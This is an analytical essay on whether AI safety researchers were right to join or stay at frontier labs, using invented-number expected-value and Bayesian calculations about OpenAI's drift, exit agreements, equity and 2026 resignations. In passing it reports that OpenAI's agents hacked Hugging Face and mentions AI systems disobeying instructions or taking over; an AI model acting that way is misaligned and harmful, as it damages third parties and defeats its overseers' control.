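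The boom since 2023 fits both Habryka's account and Christiano's. Christiano thought the public had badly underestimated language models and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most about four months. A critic could answer that OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so without RLHF the boom might have started even later.

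RLHF's part in later progress is also uncertain. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) counts it among the earliest and most influential methods of its kind, and lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that benefited. But OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, made gains that RLHF had not produced. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) raises the question of whether RLHF could ever match those gains, even with more data and computing power. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) credits InstructGPT with pioneering reinforcement learning for training language models, so critics can reasonably call RLHF a precursor of the newer systems. But the more steps there were between RLHF and those systems, the more chances other people had to make the same discovery.

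The harm also depends on which weeks were lost. Christiano argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because hardly anyone was working to reduce AI risk then. This is right if his work made all later events happen a week earlier without changing the gaps between them. But if the race after ChatGPT also shortened the time between the first popular chatbots and dangerous systems, some of the lost weeks come from a period when many more people are working on safety, and losing those does more harm.

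### Lending the lab a good name

A company with respected safety researchers can point to them when politicians propose strict rules. Idealistic engineers who would refuse to work for a reckless company may also join one that seems careful. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, called this "align-washing". Leike's remark that the Superalignment team had been an effective "retention tool" suggests that OpenAI benefited in this way.

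Some critics blame the whole movement to reduce AI risk. In 2021 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy relayed, without endorsing, a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the movement's biggest effects had been to help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Even if he was right, someone who joined in 2021 didn't cause the 2015 launch and could only have added to the company's reputation.

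A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how large that addition might be. Jacob Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers in 2022. Suppose 10 of the 100 joined because the alignment team made the company look trustworthy, and OpenAI could otherwise have filled half of those posts with equally good people. The team would then have given OpenAI five extra capabilities researchers, or one for every six of its own members. On this count, joining would still have been worthwhile if six alignment researchers together reduced the danger more than a single capabilities researcher increased it.

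Individuals differ widely from that average. The first few famous recruits provide most of the reputation, and the thirtieth adds almost nothing. The charge is therefore most serious for people such as Amodei, Christiano and Leike, who were also the hardest to replace, and it barely applies to junior researchers unknown to applicants.

Well-known researchers can take back some of the reputation they lend a lab by resigning in public, as Leike did. This happened much less before 2024 because OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged criticism. In 2021, someone who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind wrote that former insiders with a poor opinion of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say. OpenAI could therefore keep benefiting from the reputations of people who had left unhappy.

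### The 80,000 Hours dispute

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, steered some of them to OpenAI through its job board. In May 2023 Ellen complained to its staff that, under AI safety, the board listed IT support and software engineering jobs at OpenAI and product management jobs at Anthropic, with no warning about either company's record. The staff removed one listing. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours still said that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles".

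The argument intensified in mid-2024, after the Superalignment team closed and the exit agreements became public. A writer on LessWrong urged 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. The writer accepted that a few people might do good there if they had a definite plan and could keep their own judgement among colleagues with other priorities. But a job board can't select for those qualities. The writer argued that OpenAI had already had the benefit of the doubt and now had to prove that joining was worthwhile.

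The person who runs the job board replied that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing an existential catastrophe. The organization had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the company's vacancies. It kept these because they might still let someone do important work, and it did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer.

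Critics answered that readers would see an endorsement anyway. One compared the safety jobs to working as an environmental manager at the oil company BP, where someone could do useful work cleaning up spills while making the company look better than it was. Another had heard that people at OpenAI faced heavy pressure to make their safety work useful for products. A third wrote that the whole safety team had quit, and later corrected the claim.

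80,000 Hours was defending the value of particular jobs, while its critics mostly objected to advertising them to everybody. Both could be right if, for example, one reader in 50 would do a lot of good in a job and the others would achieve little and become attached to the company. The job would then be worth having, but it would be a mistake to advertise it widely without a warning.

The dispute also affects how we judge the people who used the 80,000 Hours job board. Someone who found her OpenAI job there in 2022 or 2023 seemed to be getting advice from specialists in the choice she was making. It was fairly reasonable for her to rely on that advice, and 80,000 Hours bears some of the responsibility if it misled her. She still had reason to ask former employees how OpenAI treated its safety staff, since the listings included little about this.

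### A lab without safety staff

When Ellen took his complaint to the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2024, a commenter asked whether he would prefer that nobody at the labs worked on safety. The commenter thought even safety researchers with little power could be useful. They would know what the company was doing and could use that knowledge later. Capabilities researchers might take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone worried about it. Insiders could also expose reckless behaviour, or at least leave a written record of their objections, and they would already be in place if the company's politics changed.

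Ellen replied that researchers whose work could never keep up with the growth of the models had a nearly ceremonial role. He would rather the labs left such posts empty and were honest about their recklessness. But he agreed that whistleblowing was the deciding issue. If employees were brave enough to expose bad practices, he had some hope that having safety researchers in the labs would be good overall.

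Within months, several current and former employees spoke out, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Without safety staff, the public would probably have learned much less about OpenAI, and learned it later. But Ellen hoped that whistleblowers would turn society against the companies, and that did not happen to OpenAI in 2024.

It is less clear that OpenAI itself would have behaved worse without safety researchers. Campbell thought its approach to safety was better than xAI's, which is some evidence, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what effect safety staff had. The case that they made a difference is clearest for the release rules and tests, because only insiders could have written them. Even so, a company without its own experts might have faced earlier pressure from regulators, who could not have assumed that someone responsible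 was already handling the problem.

The answer also depends on how many people stay away. If every safety researcher had refused to work at OpenAI from 2016 onwards, the company would not have had Amodei and Christiano, GPT-3 and RLHF might have come later, and whoever built them might have cared less about the risks. Nobody can say with much confidence whether that would have been safer. If only one ordinary applicant had declined, OpenAI would have had one fewer person worried about catastrophe, or a replacement who might have worried less, and it would have released its products at almost exactly the same time.

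## Calculating a verdict for joining and for staying

Whether an applicant was right to join depends on how likely the lab seemed to drift, how much good she could do if it did and if it didn't, how much harm she would do, and what else she could have done. People who argue about OpenAI often disagree on several of these questions at once without noticing. A short calculation can separate them. Because its numbers are invented, it can't prove anybody right or wrong, but it can show how far two people's estimates may differ before their verdicts differ too, and which differences could be settled from the record.

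### The value of joining

value of joining over the best alternative = (1 − *p*)*K* + *pD* − *C* − *A*

Here *p* is the probability of drift, as a careful applicant would have judged it on the day she accepted. *K* is the good she would do if the lab kept its commitments, and *D* is the good she would do if it drifted. *C* is the harm her work would do in either case, and *A* is the net good she would do in her best alternative job. Joining is sound if the result is above zero. The units are arbitrary, because doubling all four amounts doubles the result without changing its sign.

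Suppose *K* is 10, *D* is 2, *C* is 1 and *A* is 4. For an applicant who puts the chance of drift at 30%, the value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 − 4, or 2.6, so she should join. At 70% it is −0.6, and she should take the other job. The answer is zero when

*p* = (*K* − *C* − *A*) ÷ (*K* − *D*) = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

On these numbers, a researcher could be right to join a lab even if she thought it was more likely than not to drift. She could do five times as much good at a lab that kept its word as at one that didn't, which makes up for a fairly high risk of drift.

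The formula treats a lab as having either drifted by her first day or never drifted, but the timing matters a great deal. Suppose she stays five years and the lab drifts after three. She then gets three-fifths of *K* and two-fifths of *D*, or 6.8 units instead of 2, and joining would have been sound even if she had been certain of the drift. If the lab drifts after one year, she gets 3.6 units and the limit on *p* is 78%. So *p* should be the chance that the lab drifts early enough to spoil most of the job. This strengthens the case for joining in 2017 or 2018 much more than the case for joining the Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed within a year.

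### Revising the probability of drift

An applicant should change her estimate of *p* as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In a hypothetical group of 100 labs that looked just like OpenAI in 2018, 30 will later drift. Senior safety staff walk out together at nine of those 30 labs (30%). They also walk out at seven of the 70 labs that won't drift (10%), because of ambition, say, or a clash of personalities. An applicant who hears of a walkout at her lab knows that it is one of those 16, so the chance that it will drift is 9 in 16, or 56%.

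The result depends only on her starting estimate and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a walkout is at a lab that will drift than at one that won't. Here the ratio is three. It is quicker to write the starting estimate as odds, 30 to 70, and multiply the first number by the ratio. The table shows this calculation for three events.

| When | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of drift | Probability of drift |
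|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None (starting estimate) | – | 30 to 70 | 30% |
| Early 2021 | Anthropic's founders have left | 3 | 90 to 70 | 56% |
| July 2023 | OpenAI pledges computing power to Superalignment | 1/2 | 45 to 70 | 39% |
| December 2023 | The board crisis | 4 | 180 to 70 | 72% |

A ratio below 1 means that the news lowers the probability of drift. The ratio here is based on the assumption that a lab that will drift is half as likely as one that won't to make a specific promise it may have to break in public. A sceptic could reply that a lab that will drift has just as much reason to make the promise, to keep its staff from leaving. The ratio would then be 1, and the probability of drift would stay at 56% in July 2023 and reach 84% after the board crisis.

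Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each event is independent evidence. If the founders' departure and the board crisis both came from distrust of Altman, the board crisis adds less new evidence and its ratio should be lower. With a ratio of 2 instead of 4, the estimate for December 2023 falls from 72% to 56%.

Missing evidence can mislead an applicant too. Someone applying in 2021 might have been reassured that five former employees had said nothing critical. Using the earlier example of silence under exit agreements, she would have divided the odds by 4.6 and arrived at 22%. If she had known about the agreements, her estimate would have stayed a little above 50%. The 22% would have been badly wrong, but it would have been reasonable because OpenAI kept the agreements mostly hidden.

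### Verdicts by joining date

The table shows the value these probabilities give for each joining date when put into the formula. It also shows the values under two other assumptions. In the first, the researcher would leave after drift and do more good elsewhere, which raises *D* to 4. In the second, *D* stays at 2, but half of *K*, *D* and *C* would have happened without her.

| Joined | Probability of drift | Basic case | Would leave after drift | Half would have happened anyway |
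|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% | +2.6 | +3.2 | −0.7 |
| Early 2021 | 56% | +0.5 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| July 2023 | 39% | +1.9 | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| December 2023 | 72% | −0.8 | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| Highest probability at which joining is sound | | 62.5% | 83% | 12.5% |

In the basic case, joining was sound in 2018, barely sound in 2021, sound again in July 2023 and unsound by December. The July 2023 recruit gets a better verdict than the 2021 recruit, even though OpenAI closed her team ten months later, because she had a public promise of resources to rely on. The 2021 recruit had no such promise, and she knew that many of the people she would have wanted to work with had left.

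The July 2023 figure leaves out some bad news. If the report that Microsoft might gain effective control had a ratio of 1.5, the probability of drift would rise to 49%, and joining would still be sound. If a former employee's warning that disputes over speed had led to many departures also had a ratio of 1.5, the probability would rise to 59%, just under the limit for joining. An applicant who had found one or two more such warnings should have turned the job down.

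### How much replaceability matters

The last column has the strictest limit, and none of the four dates passes. That limit is questionable, though, because it comes from halving everything the researcher would do at the lab and nothing she would do elsewhere, as if the lab could easily find someone like her and a university could not. If somebody else would also have done half of her work in the alternative job, *A* falls to 2 and the limit returns to 62.5%. The result therefore depends on whether the lab post is easier to fill well than the alternative.

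The runner-up for the lab job might also do most of the harm and little of the good. If 90% of the harm but only 20% of the good would have happened anyway, the limit is 61%, almost the same as in the basic case. So a critic who argues that the researcher was replaceable has to show that the good she did was about as replaceable as the harm, and more replaceable than the work she gave up.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives reasons to keep the adjustment for replaceability small. A job offer is some evidence that the researcher would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and quick hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, in which case hiring her adds to the total work done. A smaller adjustment increases her share of the harm as well as the good, and 80,000 Hours was mainly warning people not to use replaceability as an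 excuse for harmful work.

### What would reverse a verdict

The next table shows, for each date, how much one input would have to change to reverse the basic verdict if the others stayed the same.

| Input | Assumed value | 2018 | Early 2021 | July 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K*, good without drift | 10 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| *D*, good with drift | 2 | −6.7 | 1.1 | −2.8 | 3.1 |
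| *C*, harm | 1 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| *A*, alternative | 4 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 |

The 2018 verdict is fairly robust, since it would reverse only if the harm were more than three times the assumed amount or the alternative were about two-thirds better. Either condition could well have been true for a few people. Dario Amodei's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 made his *C* far larger than an ordinary recruit's, so judging his case requires deciding whether his *K* was larger in proportion.

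The 2021 verdict is too close to call. It reverses if the starting estimate in 2018 was 36% instead of 30%, or if the founders' departure had a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 3. We will never be able to determine from archives which of those figures a careful applicant should have used. Critics who call the 2021 recruits reckless and defenders who say they were plainly right both claim more precision than anyone has.

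Some inputs are much easier to estimate from the record than others. The alternative is the easiest, because a researcher can say what other offers she had, and emails can often confirm it. It also deserves more attention than it usually gets. The table uses the same *A* for every date, which makes later decisions to join look better than they should, since 80,000 Hours notes that there are many more good jobs outside the frontier labs than there used to be. If someone with an offer from Anthropic in 2021 would have valued it at 5, joining OpenAI was unsound above a 50% chance of drift, and hers was 56%. If a recruit of July 2023 had an alternative worth 6, her limit was 37.5%, so joining was narrowly unsound at her 39% chance of drift.

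*D* is also partly observable, because OpenAI did drift and people can examine what its safety staff achieved during that time. 80,000 Hours thinks that the skills, contacts and reputation gained in a job can matter more than its direct results for someone early in her career. She keeps those whatever happens to the lab, which is a reason to set *D* well above zero for young researchers.

Harm is harder to estimate. Christiano and Habryka debated in detail how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT, and their estimates still differed severalfold. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that one more ordinary researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. That probably understates the effect of someone who works beside the people training the largest models. 80,000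 Hours is also wary of the argument because it could justify almost anything.

*K* is the least certain because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept all its commitments. The best substitute evidence is what safety staff achieved there before the drift and what similar people have done at other labs. For *p*, the record can establish which signs were public on a given day, but not how strongly each pointed to drift.

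### The option to leave

Raising *D* from 2 to 4 lifts the limit from 62.5% to 83%, so being able to leave makes a large difference. A researcher who leaves a lab that has drifted can stop contributing to the harm, take a better job and tell the public what she saw. The December 2023 recruit's decision to join is sound only because she can leave.

The option is worth nothing to someone who won't use it. If *q* is the chance that she would actually leave after drift, then

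*D* = 2 + 2*q*

The limit is 83% when *q* = 1, 71% when *q* is one half, and back to 62.5% when *q* = 0. The December 2023 recruit was right to join only if *q* was at least 53%, so she needed good reason to think that she would probably quit, not just that she could.

By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024, which gives a rough idea of *q*. If all 14 had left because of the drift, *q* would be 47% and the limit 71%, just short of what the December recruit needed. The true *q* could be lower, because OpenAI had fired at least one person who may be in the count and others may have left for ordinary reasons. It could also be higher, because some of the 16 left later.

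The exit agreements also made the option to leave less valuable. If half the gain from leaving comes from being free to speak, an employee who signs away that freedom raises *D* only to 3, even if she is certain to leave. A 2021 applicant who didn't know about the agreements would have overestimated how much good she could do by quitting.

A contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that resigning removes all of a person's bargaining power with the company, and called it "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy". Threatening to leave can therefore achieve more than leaving, as it did when OpenAI's staff stopped the "countries plan" by talking about quitting. But the threat works only if managers believe it and want to keep the person. Alex Turner guessed in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers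 quit, but would care about losing a few people who are hard to replace. If he is right, most junior researchers give up little influence by resigning, while someone like Sutskever gives up a lot.

### Judging the decision to stay

The same formula works for staying if every term refers to the future. The researcher leaves out what she has already achieved and any harm she can no longer undo, because staying or leaving won't change either. *K* and *D* become the good she could still do, and *A* becomes the value of leaving now.

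A researcher who joined in July 2023 might reconsider in January 2024. The chance of drift is now 72%, and the value of her alternatives has risen to 5 because her experience at OpenAI makes her more useful to other employers. With the other numbers unchanged, staying is worth 1.8 less than leaving, so she would be wrong to stay even though she was right to join.

A colleague might be right to stay. Suppose he tests models for dangerous abilities before release. That work needs an insider and remains useful at a careless lab, perhaps more so, so his *D* is 5 and staying is worth +0.4. A researcher who needed a large share of OpenAI's computing power had much less reason to stay once she saw that she wouldn't get it. These differences are one reason not to treat the people who stayed through 2024 as a single group, or to read each departure as a rebuke to them.

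Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, when the calculation gives a slightly positive value for joining, and told Goldman in August 2024 that he did not regret it. He thought he had learned useful things there and had "probably made a positive difference", but he regretted not leaving earlier. He had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis and said that "in retrospect, I should have just done it." He left about five months after the crisis, so by his own account he stayed at least five months too long.

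His opinion deserves some weight, since he knows what he did at OpenAI and had little reason by then to flatter the company. Hindsight bias makes him a less reliable judge of how clear things looked in the summer of 2023. Leaving sooner also might not have done more good. A resignation before the board crisis would probably have attracted less attention, and his refusal to sign the exit agreement might not have led to the agreement's exposure.

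### Money

An employee with unvested equity has a reason to delay leaving, because she receives those shares or options only if she stays until a set date. 80,000 Hours describes people at AI companies who stay longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs".

Research on other companies suggests that such pay mostly postpones departures. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied firms that gave stock options to large numbers of staff. Turnover fell by about two percentage points a year during the three years in which the options typically vested, but 87% of that reduction reversed in the fourth year. The effect appeared only when the stock market had risen since the grant, as one would expect if the money was the cause. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) looked at individual employees and found that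 their rate of quitting rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting. It estimated that options had delayed departures by three to five months.

*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018) used a change in American accounting rules as something close to an experiment. The change led 723 firms to abolish vesting periods suddenly, which let chief executives keep 33% more of their options if they left. The share who left voluntarily then rose from 5% to 21%.

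None of these researchers studied AI labs, where the sums can be much larger and the reasons for leaving are often moral. Still, a delay of three to five months would have been a large part of the time the Superalignment team existed. Some people do leave despite the financial incentive to stay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios he had left two months before any of his equity vested.

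People who leave a company normally keep their vested equity. Sutskever testified in 2026, two years after leaving OpenAI, that his stake was worth about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI's old exit agreement was an exception, but it discouraged criticism more than departure, since anyone who signed it and stayed quiet could keep their shares.

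Kokotajlo faced that choice over equity that TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts at about $2 million. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been "very tempted to just take the money". His family would have been fine either way, so he was weighing what he could donate against his freedom to criticise the company. He also considered signing and then speaking anyway, on the theory that OpenAI probably wouldn't sue him. He and his wife decided together to refuse. Soon after leaving, he wrote in a LessWrong thread, *simeon_c's Shortform*, that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. OpenAI later backed down and he kept the equity, which he could not have expected when he refused.

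### Gradual change and the influence of colleagues

People can also stay too long because no single event seems serious enough to leave over. An insider described to Vox "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Leike wrote that he had kept disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders "until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. Saunders told a podcast that during his three years there he had sometimes asked himself what path the company was on. He resigned because he did not want to end up working for what he called "the Titanic of AI" in an interview quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

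Bayes' rule shows why such changes are easy to miss. Suppose an employee thinks in July 2023 that the chance of drift is 39%, and then sees five small incidents, each only 1.3 times as likely at a lab that is drifting as at one that isn't. Each incident should raise her estimate by no more than about seven points, but together they should raise it to 70%, almost as high as the board crisis did in one step. If she dismisses each incident because it proves nothing by itself, her estimate will still be 39% after the fifth.

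A researcher who joins a lab may change her mind because of the people around her. 80,000 Hours reports warnings that this can happen at frontier labs for reasons people would not endorse, and points out that employees are selected for believing in the company's decisions. It also allows that colleagues might persuade her with good arguments, but she can't easily tell the difference from inside, so it advises employees to keep friends and intellectual contacts elsewhere. Kokotajlo thought it unsurprising that each company concludes that its winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity, because its staff have an incentive to think so.

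Loyalty also makes it harder to leave. Turner lists equity, social bonds with colleagues and "a self-image tied to the company" among the pressures on someone who has a say in a company's decisions. A researcher who has hired people, promised them that the work matters and asked them to trust her will find it hard to leave before they do. One can sympathise with these decent motives without concluding that staying was sound.

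Some evidence suggests that people generally wait too long to make big changes. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) had people who faced a major life decision toss a coin. Those whose toss came up for change were much more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier than those whose toss came up for carrying on as before. Happiness is a poor measure of whether a safety researcher would have done more good elsewhere, but the result suggests that someone who has wavered for months about leaving should not treat staying as the safe choice.

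### Writing down exit conditions

A recruit is more likely to leave when she should if she decides in advance what would make her go. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes similar promises that AI companies have made about their models, under which a company must have certain protections in place if a certain situation arises. People can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about how soon the danger will come. Similarly, an optimistic recruit and her most sceptical friend could have agreed in July 2023 on what would count as a broken promise, even if she put the chance of one at 20% and he put it at 80%.

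A useful condition names something observable, a date and a response. Someone joining the Superalignment team could have written, "If we don't have a written schedule for the 20% by October, I will ask Leike and Murati for one. If we still have none by January, I will start looking for another job." Another condition might have been, "If the board loses its power to overrule the chief executive, I will decide within a month whether to stay, and discuss it first with two people outside the company." A promise to leave "if OpenAI stops taking safety seriously" would have been nearly useless, because she could have debated indefinitely whether that had happened.

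Such notes, if dated, would also help anyone judging her later, who would otherwise have to rely on her memory of what she expected, how likely she thought drift was and what she meant by it. Some recruits keep similar records. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written just before its author started on a frontier lab's safety team, sets out the considerations on both sides. If it also included a probability of drift and a few exit conditions, a list like that would let a judge fill in much of the formula without guessing.

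Hardly anyone can foresee exactly how a lab will change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised this objection to safety charters for companies in an interview that Turner quotes, saying that people who set firm limits years ahead will probably put them in the wrong places. Turner answers that a principle is valuable because a person commits to it beforehand and so can't talk himself out of it later. Hassabis has a point about details, since few recruits in 2021 would have thought to write a condition about exit paperwork. But a condition can require a serious review instead of an automatic resignation, and an employee who then stays has to say what she has learned that justifies staying.

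Employees could also turn the exercise into a formality. In *When would you leave Anthropic*, the blogger lovkush describes suggesting to a capabilities researcher at the company that lab staff should publish their red lines. The researcher expected people to copy a standard statement with no consequences. lovkush then proposed that staff declare every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave, and later suggested a private conversation with an outsider instead. The researcher seemed to agree that regular conversations would be useful, but the two parted without exchanging contact details.

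A public commitment is harder to ignore than a private one. Turner argues that someone who has signed a pledge and whose employer then appears to cross the line has three honest options: explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce it, or quit. Observers can check which option the person chose, though not always why. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a pledge against supporting autonomous weapons, and Turner criticised him for staying after Google made a deal with the Pentagon that did not rule them out. Dean left some weeks later to found a company. Turner counts that as honouring the pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects the departure to the deal.

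## Applying the test to people who joined or stayed after 2024

Anyone who joined a frontier lab in 2025 could use OpenAI's record to decide in advance what would make her leave. By the summer of 2024 she could read about OpenAI's exit agreements, the end of its Superalignment team and that team's disputes over computing power. From May 2026 she could also read sworn testimony about skipped safety reviews. The news about the exit agreements made it obvious to ask what she would have to sign when she left, and someone who never asked had not taken reasonable care. She also had more people to ask, because many safety researchers had left OpenAI and most of them were now free to talk.

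This record is direct evidence only about OpenAI, but it is relevant to competitors too. Anthropic also relies on a written safety policy and an unusual board, and OpenAI's history shows how such safeguards can weaken when a company needs money. An applicant in 2025 would have needed some reason to think Anthropic was different before giving it the same 30% chance of drift that a careful applicant might have given OpenAI in 2018. One possible reason was that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after seeing several of these problems firsthand.

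### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Unlike most recruits, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, explained his move to Anthropic before he started. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would help with the "model spec", which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. He thought the work suited his background, and he expected to learn a great deal from seeing a frontier lab up close, even if he didn't stay.

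Carlsmith took seriously the objection that this work might not matter much. Most of the catastrophic risk may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions. Better instructions would then achieve little, because the hard part is building a system that follows a rule against taking over the world, not writing the rule. He replied that an obedient system could still do terrible damage by carrying out badly written instructions. He also expected the content of a spec to affect how well training can enforce it, and thought the work might help with other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

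His case for Anthropic itself was cautious. Only a frontier lab can do certain useful things, such as alignment research on the newest models, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He preferred a world with Anthropic to one without it, but he pointed out that this comparison is misleading unless it accounts for what the company's staff would otherwise be doing. He was wary of any argument that depended on Anthropic acting well even when doing so would cripple its business.

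He did not think his decision depended on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever her employer is already doing, but her own work may do enough good to outweigh that. The formula for joining also allows for this.

In the rest of the essay, Carlsmith estimated a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them, Anthropic included, to try. One reader commented that this was a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested that he lobby for an international treaty instead. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections and replies differently.

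Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that question. An outsider can follow nearly every other step of his reasoning but still can't tell whether joining was his best option.

He had asked some of the right questions beforehand. He agreed with Anthropic that the company would approve what he published about his work there, and that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that losing this freedom would be a strong reason to leave. But he admitted that he had not looked in detail at complaints that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy. He should have, because changes to a written policy are among the easiest signs of drift to check. The omission was less serious because he was not relying on the policy to keep the company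 safe.

Carlsmith's pay drew the sharpest questions. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone helping to judge Claude would accept shares that might lose value if he judged it unsafe. An Anthropic employee wrote that holding shares had hardly any effect on the advice they gave inside the company. Someone else replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed the conflict of interest was real. He said the sum was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could donate it and partly because he cared about his own security and his family. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it, although giving them up may get harder as their value rises.

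His most concrete condition for leaving is the one about writing. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. He did not say what should trigger this. Another reader quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic too. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping could achieve, since governments and rivals might take the warning seriously or might dismiss it and carry on. He did not think he could name in advance a test result that would make him stop.

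Unclear signs are much more likely than clear ones, so an employee who follows Karnofsky's rule will probably have to make a political judgement under heavy pressure. She therefore has good reason to decide early whom to consult outside the company.

On the evidence he published, Carlsmith made a careful decision. It was sound unless he had turned down something clearly better.

### Who blames the employer and who blames the race

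Several researchers left the leading labs in 2026 and publicly explained why. Some criticised their employer, but others mainly objected to the race between the labs.

| Who left | Job | Main target | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Unclear | It is hard to act on one's values |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Employer | Google's deal with the Pentagon |
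| Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | The race | Competition makes every lab neglect safety |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety researcher, Google DeepMind | The race | Alignment research needs more time |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher on model training, Anthropic | The race, and both his employers | Labs are gambling with people's lives |
| David Robinson | Leader of safety reporting, OpenAI | Employer | OpenAI launches too fast and fixes problems afterwards |

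Sharma's letter of February 2026 is the hardest to interpret. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not say why he was leaving. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) adds that he was worried about a series of connected crises, not only AI, and that many commentators guessed he had left over compromises on safety. They may be right, but Sharma did not give that reason, so his letter is not proof of drift at Anthropic.

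Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week, was much more specific. Tech Brew reported that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT and feared OpenAI would break its promises to label the ads and stop them from influencing answers. Outsiders will be able to check whether OpenAI keeps those promises.

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that his concern was "not about one particular company". He thought competition pushed every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he thought Anthropic had avoided an equally serious incident partly through luck. He wanted to hold AI progress at its present pace, and doubted that governments would act while the public could not see what was happening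 inside the labs.

Engels left Google DeepMind at about the same time. He had enjoyed his work there, and he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026). He thought there was "a terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that his colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned over the pace of development.

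Benton and Engels both chose METR, an independent testing organisation that by 2026 had become a much more attractive alternative to working at a lab. After the Hugging Face attack, METR led an outside investigation and, with Redwood Research, analysed more than 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. In 2021, hardly any job outside a lab let researchers study a frontier model's misbehaviour so closely.

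Neither man mainly accused his lab of breaking its promises. A researcher can leave a lab that has kept all its promises, either because she now thinks they were never enough or because she has found a better job. Departures like theirs are therefore weaker evidence that a lab has changed course than the 2024 departures from OpenAI.

### Coxon and Robinson

Coxon is a borderline case of a safety researcher because he worked on how to train models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

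He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he must have joined around May 2026. By then OpenAI's record was public, and he knew the company from the inside. Moving to a lab whose staff took the risks more seriously was a reasonable response to what he disliked about OpenAI. But Anthropic's argument for staying in the race was already public. Carlsmith had discussed it at length six months earlier, and a few conversations with Anthropic's staff would have shown him how widely they accepted it.

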